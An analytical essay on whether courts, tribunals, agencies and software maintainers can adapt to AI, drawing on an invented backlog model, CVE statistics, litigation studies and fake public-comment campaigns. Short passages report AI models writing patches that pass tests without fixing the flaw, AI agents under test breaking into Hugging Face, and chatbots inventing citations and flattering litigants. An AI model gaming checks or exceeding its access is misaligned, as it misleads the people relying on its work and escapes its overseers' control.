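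If AI belongs with markets and bureaucracies, it is not the first system to change the institutions expected to adapt to it. Markets and bureaucracies have done so for two centuries, and societies have often managed to correct them. But the comparison offers little reassurance, because the record now includes a famine as well as the steady improvement of the car. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim otherwise. They expect AI to solve some problems and create others, and they decline to predict which will outweigh the other.

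### Replacing the people who adapt

Earlier technologies provide many precedents for how AI could affect institutions through information and leverage, but far fewer for automation. NELA could deceive readers and the Southern Pacific could put pressure on a commissioner, but neither could do the commissioner's thinking. The accountants who examined the utilities' books in the 1930s had to work out for themselves what the books meant. An agency today could ask an AI system to read the accounts, identify the abuse and draft a law against it. This ability to replace the judgement of the people who adapt institutions is the best candidate for what is new about AI.

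Earlier technologies replaced some human judgement, but each did one narrow job according to rules that people had written. Traffic lights replaced the police officers who decided whose turn it was at busy junctions, computers settled simple welfare claims long before chatbots existed, and Chicago's grades replaced the buyer's own inspection of the grain. When the grades turned out to be unfair, farmers, judges and legislators still had to decide what to do, and the grading system had not made them worse at deciding.

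The closest precedent may be a set of rules, the sentencing guidelines that the United States introduced for federal courts in 1987. A table gave a range of sentences for each combination of the crime's seriousness and the defendant's criminal record, and judges had to choose from that range, with limited exceptions. Congress wanted similar offenders to receive similar sentences, but many judges thought the table ignored too much about each person. More than 200 of them ruled the system unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989. In 2005 the Court made the guidelines advisory, on the separate ground that they violated the right to a jury trial.

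Federal judges therefore got back much of their discretion after 18 years, which suggests that an institution can recover after losing part of its judgement. The judges had some advantages that people working with AI might lack. The sentencing table was public, so anyone could see which factors it included and left out. The judges who objected in 1988 had also sentenced people without it and could compare the results. Yet judges still have to calculate the guideline range before they choose a sentence, and by 2005 many had never worked any other way.

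Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials' judgement in the way its keenest supporters hope. Officials must constantly choose between aims that have no common measure. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians, and no formula could settle that. They also cite research on cases that don't fit the rules. A human official may use such a case to work out what the policy ought to mean, while an algorithm applies its existing categories, sometimes with great confidence.

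AI's recent results in mathematics weaken part of this argument, because they show that AI can handle some new problems. But a mathematician can check a proof, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether an unusual benefit claim deserved an exception. AI can also replace human judgement without being good at it. Farrell and Shalizi note that Elon Musk's government efficiency project, known as DOGE, gave AI various open-ended tasks in American agencies, often with very bad results.

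AI therefore differs from earlier technologies partly in how many kinds of decision it can take over. Grain grades and sentencing tables each took over one kind, and other people could notice when a decision was wrong. Officials could use the same AI model to recommend a decision, review a complaint about it and advise the legislature on whether to change the rule. An official could refuse to use one model for all three tasks. If nobody refused, a mistake in the model could go unnoticed at every stage where a person might once have caught it.

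## When a technology's effect on institutions would defeat adaptation

Electricity, cars, railways and the telegraph all changed the institutions that had to respond to them, and most of those institutions still adapted. So the fact that AI affects courts or newspapers is not enough reason to doubt that they will adapt to it. The effect might be helpful, or it might be harmful but too small to matter, as when the utilities' propaganda was too weak to stop Congress from breaking up their holding companies. People might also be able to reverse a harmful effect, as the Supreme Court did when it made the sentencing guidelines advisory.

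Direction, size and reversibility also affect one another, which is easier to see with numbers.

### An invented court

Imagine a court that receives 1,000 cases a year and can decide 1,000, so nobody waits. (The court and all its figures are invented.) Then AI makes it cheaper to sue. The court's load, the number of new cases, grows by 20 percent a year for five years and then stays at about 2,490. Its capacity, the number of cases it can decide properly in a year, also grows, but more slowly. Cases it cannot reach join a backlog:

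*B*ₜ = *B*ₜ₋₁ + *L*ₜ − *C*ₜ (but never less than zero)

*C*ₜ = *C*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *g* − *d* × *B*ₜ₋₁ ÷ *C*ₜ₋₁)

*B* is the backlog at the end of year *t*, *L* is the load and *C* is the capacity. Capacity grows at rate *g* when there is no backlog, and *d* is how much a backlog slows that growth. Dividing the backlog by capacity gives the backlog in years of work, so a court with 3,000 cases waiting and a capacity of 1,500 cases a year has a two-year backlog.

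Suppose first that capacity grows by 10 percent a year and a backlog does no damage. The backlog peaks near 3,950 cases in year 9, and the court clears it in year 15. This is roughly what adaptation optimists expect, a long and unpleasant delay followed by recovery. An observer in year 8 would see a backlog that had grown every year and might wrongly conclude that the court was failing.

Suppose that a backlog makes it harder for the court to improve. Experienced judges resign, and the staff who would have designed a better procedure spend their days on urgent cases. Capacity growth drops by 5 percentage points for each year's worth of backlog, so for every 20 cases waiting, the court loses the capacity to decide one case a year.

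The difference is hard to spot at first. In year 3 the court can decide 1,309 cases, compared with 1,331 if the backlog did no damage. But its capacity peaks near 1,500 in year 6 and then shrinks. By year 10 about 8,200 cases are waiting, and the court can decide hardly more cases than it could at the start. It never catches up, even though the load stopped growing after year 5.

AI tools might also help the court. If they raised its capacity growth to 15 percent a year and a backlog did no damage, the backlog would peak near 1,350 in year 6. The table adds two cases, one with less damage and one with both the tools and the damage.

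| Yearly capacity growth with no backlog | Growth lost per year's worth of backlog | Largest backlog | Year the court clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | about 3,950, in year 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 2 points | about 6,080, in year 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 5 points | keeps growing | never |
| 15% | none | about 1,350, in year 6 | 9 |
| 15% | 5 points | about 1,710, in year 7 | 11 |

In three of the five cases, a backlog makes the court worse at adapting, but the court still recovers in two of those three. So a critic could prove that AI weakens a court's ability to adapt and still be wrong that adaptation will fail. The critic also needs to know roughly how large the damage is compared with whatever is helping the court.

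Timing also matters for the court that loses 5 points of growth for each year's worth of backlog. If the AI tools start to help in year 4, the backlog peaks near 5,570 cases in year 14 and then falls, but if they start to help in year 5, the court never recovers. Nobody working there would notice anything special about year 5, because the court would be deciding more cases than ever.

### What the model leaves out

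Nobody has measured the 5-point figure, and the model's rule for damage eventually becomes absurd, with the court's capacity falling to zero in year 13. A real government would probably step in before then. Litigants also respond to delay. Some settle or give up, which reduces the load, while a defendant who benefits from delay may file more motions. Courts can also ration filings.

The most serious omission is the quality of decisions. The model treats every decided case alike, so a judge could double the court's capacity by no longer reading the evidence. Some of the resulting mistakes would lead to appeals and add to the load. But where the people who lost could not afford to appeal, the court's figures would look excellent despite the mistakes.

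This problem most affects the optimistic rows of the table, which rest on the assumption that AI tools let the court decide more cases without making worse decisions. If the tools introduced mistakes that nobody caught, the court with the smallest backlog might do the most harm.

### Software flaws in 2026

Software security offers a comparison, with better figures than most institutions have. When someone finds a flaw that an attacker could use, it usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The software's maintainers then have to check the report and fix the code.

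A few months into 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 new CVE entries for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, as Loupia reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Loupia's figures come from VulnCheck, a security company that thinks AI accounts for most of the rise. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that the organisations that issue CVE numbers have also been clearing old backlogs, and that many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time.

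The harm has grown more slowly than the number of new flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable. The Next Web reports that the share was as high as 2.7 percent in late 2023.

The percentage is less reassuring than it looks, though. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which in itself raises the total of recorded flaws, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. A stable share of a much larger total also means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Google's researchers, who count more narrowly, found 141 in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Defenders also have less time, as the median gap between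 a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Fixes for AI-discovered software flaws have lagged behind reports, at least where outsiders can count them. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger. In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By the calculation in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added 11,813 findings to its total over the previous two months, but only 15 fixes.

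Checking the reports is part of the difficulty. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic has since started offering maintainers a free scanner and letting them check the results, which moves some of this work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws.

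The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. It omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026). Large companies now fix far more flaws than they used to. Oracle fixed 1,449 in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, according to Olivier (2026) in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*. A company with thousands of engineers can use AI to find its own flaws and then assign people to fix them, whereas a volunteer may only get more emails reporting flaws.

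Some of the rules have changed quickly by the standards of railway regulation. Since October, the curl project has told people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, and only serious ones privately. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told federal agencies to rank flaws by risk, based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, and how much control it would give. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to act.

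Speed can hide poor work, however. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six flaws is a small sample, and newer models may do better. But a maintainer who counted those patches as repairs would have made the same mistake as a court that counts careless judgments as decided cases.

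Adapting is also easier in software security than in the courts. A tester can often check a repair by trying the attack again, but nobody can rerun a custody dispute to see whether the judge was right. A good repair also protects everyone who installs it and removes a flaw that someone would otherwise have found later. Unlike a court working through lawsuits, maintainers overwhelmed by a search for flaws this year could therefore have less to do in future, as long as new code doesn't add flaws faster than they fix them.

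### Would people simply put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the best-known accounts of gradual AI risk leave out correcting feedback, which would slow the process down. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He says both include only amplifying feedback, where each harm makes the others worse. People in these accounts do little to resist their society's decline, just as nobody in the invented court protests.

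Jedlička finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. He thinks the workers AI displaces may be better able to organise than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals.

Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough of them believe that AI is about to take over their society, they may restrict it before it can, making the prediction false. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". He also expects countries to follow different paths, with decline in some but not necessarily all, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government has tighter control over companies.

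The charge that these accounts include only amplifying feedback goes a little too far, since Kulveit and colleagues consider one obvious correction, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, and give reasons to think it would fail. But Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict. They mostly assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt.

Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance succeeds. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the machines stayed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief, and that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever put it down. His argument suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but the decline could be violent instead.

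The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance usually works through the same institutions that AI may weaken. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the workers. People who sue need a court with time to hear them, and a voter backlash achieves little unless legislators fear losing their seats. If AI weakens those institutions, it weakens resistance too, so critics have not overlooked a separate corrective force. In the invented court, public anger might persuade the government to pay for more judges, but only if the government still had to care about it.

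This reply also has limits, because people can refuse to use a product without asking a court or a legislature, and AI is unlikely to weaken every institution at the same time. If courts are overloaded, a city council may still work, and people can take their complaints there.

Schools provide an early example of correcting feedback. The two largest school districts in the United States blocked ChatGPT on their networks, Los Angeles in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, and New York City in January 2023. Officials worried about cheating and about how much students would learn, so they responded to AI's arrival by restricting it rather than steadily becoming dependent on it. New York lifted its block in May 2023, so the restriction was easy to undo.

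The districts could act quickly because they control their own networks and classrooms. Teachers can still ask pupils to write by hand to see what they can do alone, and parents can press officials for a change. But blocking a website at school does not stop a child from using it at home. The example shows that schools could try to correct course when chatbots were new. It is weaker evidence that courts could do the same, because they have no such control over litigants.

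### Questions to ask of each institution

**Is the workload outgrowing capacity?** The backlog measured in years of work is a better guide than whether the backlog is growing, because the invented court that recovers and the one that fails look much alike for several years. In the court whose backlog does no damage, it levels off at about 1.8 years, while in the court that fails it passes three years in year 7 and keeps rising. Another sign is whether anyone still has time to improve the procedures, as Stenberg evidently did when he changed curl's rules during a flood of reports.

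**Can people still notice errors?** The backlog model doesn't cover error detection, because it includes only the number of cases the court decides. Someone has to be able to check the work without relying on the AI system that produced it, and people harmed by an error need a way to complain. Even a benefits office with no backlog might be rejecting valid claims in seconds, and it would learn of its mistake only if the claimants understood the decision well enough to challenge it.

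**Can people undo the change?** *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary radiology department that adopts AI. Junior doctors learn from scans the AI has already marked, while senior doctors get less practice and stop catching the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from the doctors' approval of its suggestions. A hospital could cancel the software contract in a day, but it might need years to train doctors who can read scans without AI. Trivedi and colleagues warn that once people settle into a bad arrangement like this, leaving it may be very difficult or even impossible.

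These questions depend on one another. If a hospital noticed the problem in the first year, it could send its junior doctors back to unmarked scans while its senior doctors were still there to teach them. If it noticed after the senior doctors had retired, it would have to find teachers elsewhere. Even a reversible change will stay in place if the people who could reverse it have no reason to, for example because the software saves the hospital money and patients have nowhere else to go.

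## Courts

Courts are the easiest institution to check against the backlog model, because clerks record when each case starts and ends. Two large studies used US federal records to study what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tribunals in Australia and England have their own figures.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. ("Pro se" means representing oneself in court.) Before ChatGPT, plaintiffs had no lawyer in 11.3 percent of cases, a share that had hardly changed in years. It then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Total filings grew by only 2.9 percent on average, because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases. So at first the mix of cases changed more than the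 total number.

To look for AI's part in this, Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, taken from the online archive CourtListener. All concerned civil rights or a mixed group of other federal statutes, two areas where self-representation had risen sharply. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features typical of AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary) and flagged those with high combined scores. Some complaints had scored that high before ChatGPT existed. The flagged share rose above that baseline by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

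The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. Among freely written complaints, the flagged ones cited about a third more law per thousand words than unflagged ones from the same period. Of the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones. Nearly 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39 percent of the unflagged cases. Few plaintiffs in either group won, and the difference in their win rates could easily be due to chance.

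Cohen-Sasson suggests that the poor results may arise because chatbots add citations without improving the facts a judge needs, because easier drafting brings in weaker cases, or because chatbots' flattering responses convince people they will win. The study can't separate these explanations. Many recent cases are also still open, so the results overrepresent cases that ended quickly. The method also misses people who used a chatbot only for research or light editing, so the poor results may apply mainly to people who filed chatbot drafts with few changes.

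In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analyzed 46 million entries from court dockets, which list everything that parties file and judges order. By the second quarter of 2025, a case with a self-represented party produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number of such cases also grew, so their total entries per court rose by 158 percent. Entries per case also rose by 23 percent when both sides had lawyers.

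Yet cases took no longer to finish, and their outcomes barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share dismissed rose only from about 60 to 63 percent. This small change can be reconciled with Cohen-Sasson's result. If about one complaint in six is flagged, and judges dismiss flagged complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by little more than one point.

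Someone must have absorbed the extra work, but neither study can show whether judges and clerks worked longer hours or read less carefully. The backlog model could not detect less careful reading either.

### Whether AI is the cause

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, but their critics think they still attribute too much of it to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that more Americans were falling behind on their debts. But people who can't pay their debts usually end up as defendants, and the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly while the number with a self-represented plaintiff almost doubled.

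A better argument in the same critique is that some people may have sued because the government had stopped suing on their behalf. The largest yearly jump came in 2025, when the Trump administration froze new civil rights cases at the Justice Department and the consumer protection agency dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions.

Georgetown also distrusts the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI writing in 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. Such tools can mistake writing by non-native English speakers for AI writing, and Georgetown says the accuracy study that Shah and Levy cite for this one did not use legal text. But the software flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which is fairly good evidence that it rarely mistakes human-written legal text for AI writing. By early 2026 it flagged 18 percent, in a sample that included complaints by lawyers.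 So the use of AI to write complaints is growing, though people who used a chatbot to write one might have sued anyway.

### Tribunals in Australia and England

The best evidence that AI brings in new cases comes from the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, because it has studied how applicants use AI. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, nearly the record for a full year. The tribunal expected its workload to have grown by more than 70 percent in three years, or about 19 percent a year, close to the 20 percent in the invented court. Figures from DEWR, Australia's employment department, show that staff were processing only 57 percent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 percent.

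iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that when the Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, tried ChatGPT, it wrote a dismissal claim and a witness statement in under ten minutes and made up part of the story. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early results from the Commission's research, which suggested that 40 to 50 percent of applicants in dismissal cases used AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's (2026) summary of the final findings, chatbots made people more confident about applying and helped them past the point where they would once have given up. The chatbots also steered people who did not qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards another kind of claim.

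The number of open employment tribunal cases in England and Wales rose from 45,751 to 68,192 in the year to January 2026, according to BCLP's *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* (2026). People disagree about how much of this is due to AI. didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* cites minutes in which the tribunals' presidents blame AI for a 39 percent rise in claims. But Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026), discussing research by the Work Rights Centre, says the backlog was not caused by an unprecedented surge in claims.

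The tribunals have also become less able to handle claims. They closed 19.6 percent fewer cases than the year before and have 19 percent fewer judges than in 2022, according to Labour Hub's *‘Four years for a hearing’* (2026). In the overload argument, Hammond assumes that capacity grows too slowly, but here it shrank, and AI did not cause the fall in the number of judges.

### Invented law in filings and rulings

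Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material such as false citations. It listed more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025 and has grown since. It undercounts false citations because it omits those that no court noticed or wrote about.

Some court rulings have included invented law. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. The wife appealed, and a higher court threw the order out in June 2025. The next month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. Neals later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool.

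In all three cases, the other side found the mistakes. A court ruling usually has a loser with a strong reason to check it, which is a safeguard many institutions lack. This safeguard is much weaker if the loser has no lawyer or never turned up, as often happens in debt collection suits.

### AI as a judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, while precedent made little difference. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. In Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 applied the governing law correctly every time on a problem that judges got right about half the time.

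GPT-5 may be a better judge than a human in many routine disputes. But when human judges strain to avoid a harsh result, they are sometimes reacting to a bad rule, and their discomfort can lead a higher court or a legislature to change it. A court that applied every rule perfectly would lose that signal. AI's answers may also be inconsistent. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites Posner and Saran's work alongside a paper by Jonathan Choi, who found that a model's reading of a legal text could change with the wording of the question.

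Private arbitration has gone further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no live witnesses. It drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. Both sides have to agree to use it, which makes arbitration a safer place to experiment than a public court.

Official rules leave decisions to people. Shah and Levy say that US federal judges may not use AI to draft opinions, but the judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 is looser. It lets judges and their staff experiment with AI but warns them not to hand over core functions such as deciding cases. The Australian tribunal rules out generative AI for its decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, but uses AI to help sort workplace agreements that need its approval. Software compares the agreements'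 clauses and flags possible problems, staff write a report, and a member of the tribunal decides. This is a sensible division of work, though a member who relies on the report might miss a problem that the software didn't flag.

### How long the response took

Individual judges responded to AI within months, while whole court systems took years.

| Date | Response | Months after ChatGPT's release |
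|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A federal judge in Texas makes lawyers certify that they have checked any AI-written text | 6 |
| June 2023 | A federal judge in New York fines lawyers $5,000 for citing invented cases | 7 |
| December 2023 | Judges in England and Wales receive official guidance on AI | 13 |
| July 2025 | The US federal judiciary issues interim guidance to judges and staff | 32 |
| August 2025 | The US judiciary publishes a draft evidence rule on machine output | 33 |
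| March 2026 | Australia's workplace tribunal publishes draft disclosure rules | 40 |
| October 2026 | The Australian rules take effect | 47 |

Part of the Australian delay came before anyone wrote a rule. Hatcher said the tribunal took a while to work out why applications were rising (QLS Proctor, *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit*, 2026). Four years is still short compared with the 35 that Americans took to regulate railway rates effectively. But the tribunal's applications grew by a fifth every year during the delay, and no legislature's railway business grew that fast while it deliberated.

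A draft US evidence rule would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine output that a party presents without an expert witness, such as an AI system's estimate of a car's speed. The rule is not in force, and Law360 reported that the judiciary has moved closer to shelving its AI rulemaking.

Fines are quicker, but they mostly deter people who expect to return to court. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* counts at least 24 self-represented litigants whom US courts have fined over AI use since mid-2023, a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands who now file each year. In Cohen-Sasson's study, 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before. Someone suing a landlord for the first time, unlike a lawyer, probably won't hear when others are fined.

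The Australian rules are meant to reach these people before they file. Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* explains that anyone who uses generative AI must disclose it, then check and correct the document. Witness evidence must reflect what the witness knows, in their own words. These rules should reduce errors but do little to reduce the number of filings. A pilot scheme may do more, because staff contact both sides within about 14 days, often before the employer has responded, and try to settle the dispute informally. The tribunal says this closes many cases quickly.

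### Suing the AI companies

Courts can also act on the companies whose products cause problems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

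California seems to have the easier case, since it can point to an event and a victim. The nonprofits are suing under state laws against unfair business practices and rely partly on company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. A judge may well think that a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. Even an unsuccessful suit could be useful, though, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents and make its employees testify under oath. The investigators who exposed the American electricity companies in the 1930s needed much the same powers.

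Lawsuits also offer a partial answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a plaintiff doesn't need economic leverage to make the state answer for its decisions. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose public health funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. She sued, and the court agreed that the state had denied her due process, because nobody could tell what the algorithm took into account or why it had reached its result.

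Her case depended on a judge having the time to hear it and the power to make the state obey. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI was still at an early stage seven months after it began, and AI companies released several new models in that time.

### More justice or longer queues?

Some of the new claims are good. Gregory Baker, a casual lecturer in computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, used AI to help him argue that his job was no longer really casual. McNamara (2026) reports in *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* that he won the first judgment under a new Australian law on the subject. The ruling also clarifies the law for other casual workers and their employers. Another worker's use of AI in the same tribunal ended with a bill for $1,230, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

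In US federal courts, settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, counting only cases that ended within 180 days. People without lawyers win fewer than 1 percent of these cases outright, so a settlement is usually their best hope of getting anything. Some defendants presumably pay to get rid of weak claims, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

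The number of self-represented plaintiffs rose by more than half, while the share of them who got their court fees waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Because that share fell, Cohen-Sasson doubts that the poorest people have gained much. But if those shares hold across all self-represented plaintiffs, the number with fee waivers still rose by roughly 30 percent, so poor people seem to have gained something from AI, though better-off people have gained more.

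A rise in valid claims is a benefit even when it strains a court, and it can help a society adapt, because courts never learn about harms that nobody can afford to sue over. The benefit shrinks if the queue becomes too long, because strong claims have to wait alongside weak ones. One London claim from January 2025 has a hearing date in 2029. By then witnesses will have forgotten things, and a worker who needed the money may have settled for very little. American federal courts have so far taken in more people without making them wait longer, so the gain in access probably outweighs the strain there, but it may not in the English employment tribunals.

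### Are courts still able to adapt?

The backlog in the English employment tribunals is alarming. At the rate they closed cases in the year to January 2026, the open cases would take about two and a half years to clear. A year earlier, the figure was about 1.3 years. In the hypothetical court that recovered, it never went much above 1.8 years. Even if the tribunals had closed as many cases as the year before, the backlog would have grown by about 15,000 cases. The government expects its new employment law to bring 18 percent more cases, yet it has planned fewer sitting days. More judges would help, and a government could pay for them, so the backlog looks more like the result of neglect than of a limit on what courts can do.

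The US federal courts show no such spiral, and the Australian tribunal still has time to try new procedures, although its budget is tight. Workloads could eventually grow much faster than any of these figures suggest. Kolt expects AI agents to use the courts themselves, for instance by suing a supplier that failed to deliver data they had bought. The number of people with a grievance and the patience to pursue it would then no longer limit the number of lawsuits.

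Courts are better placed than most institutions to notice errors because they have opposing parties, written reasons and appeals. But which errors they notice depends on whether the parties can afford to look for them. A company that loses a case will have its lawyers check the ruling line by line, while a tenant may not know that a citation can be false. Software that automatically checked every citation would protect both.

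Most of what courts have done with AI so far is easy to undo. Judges Neals and Wingate replaced their rulings, and the Australian tribunal could stop using its sorting software at any time. But the tribunal's general manager hopes to save money through automation and by not replacing some of the staff who leave. If that happens, fewer people there will know how to check an agreement without the software.

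## Legislatures and government agencies

Unlike a court, which hears from the parties to a dispute, an agency that writes a rule has to hear from anyone the rule might affect. American agencies do this through notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft, lets anyone comment on it and then issues a final rule that responds to the comments, as GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) Often hardly anyone comments. Of ten proposed tax rules that GAO picked at random, four drew five comments or fewer.

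An agency reviewing public comments on a draft must consider every relevant point, but Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the law does not require it to consider how many people made the point. In principle, one engineer who has found a flaw in the draft should count for more than 10,000 form letters, but journalists report the totals and politicians notice them. Letters used to take effort to write, so a large number of them suggested that many people cared, but AI removes most of that effort.

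### Fake letters before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission consulted the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Internet providers that supported the repeal had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million, mostly in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student in California who opposed the repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

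The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, so fake support was cheap even before chatbots could write it. The commission's chairman had said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance, and the commission repealed the rule that December. New York was still fining companies involved in the scheme in 2023, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticised the fines as far too small.

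Many of the net neutrality comments repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could write emails that would pass for a constituent's own. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails.

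Legislative offices routinely answer a lot of mail, so a reply does not show that a legislator believed a letter, let alone changed a vote because of it. But a legislator who cannot tell AI-written letters from human ones learns less from the inbox about what voters think. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, so even the small difference in reply rates may have disappeared.

### The gas furnace vote

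In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted seven to five to reject a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district's staff estimated that the plan would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but before this vote it received more than 20,000, all against the plan.

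The comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. The regulator's staff became suspicious and contacted some of the senders, about 175 according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three of them said they had not written to the regulator.

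Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the letters were fake, and people whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The consultant who ran it says he helped residents voice real concerns about cost, and points out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rules in court. The letters may not have decided the vote, but insiders told the Times that they almost certainly influenced it. A switch by two members would have reversed the result.

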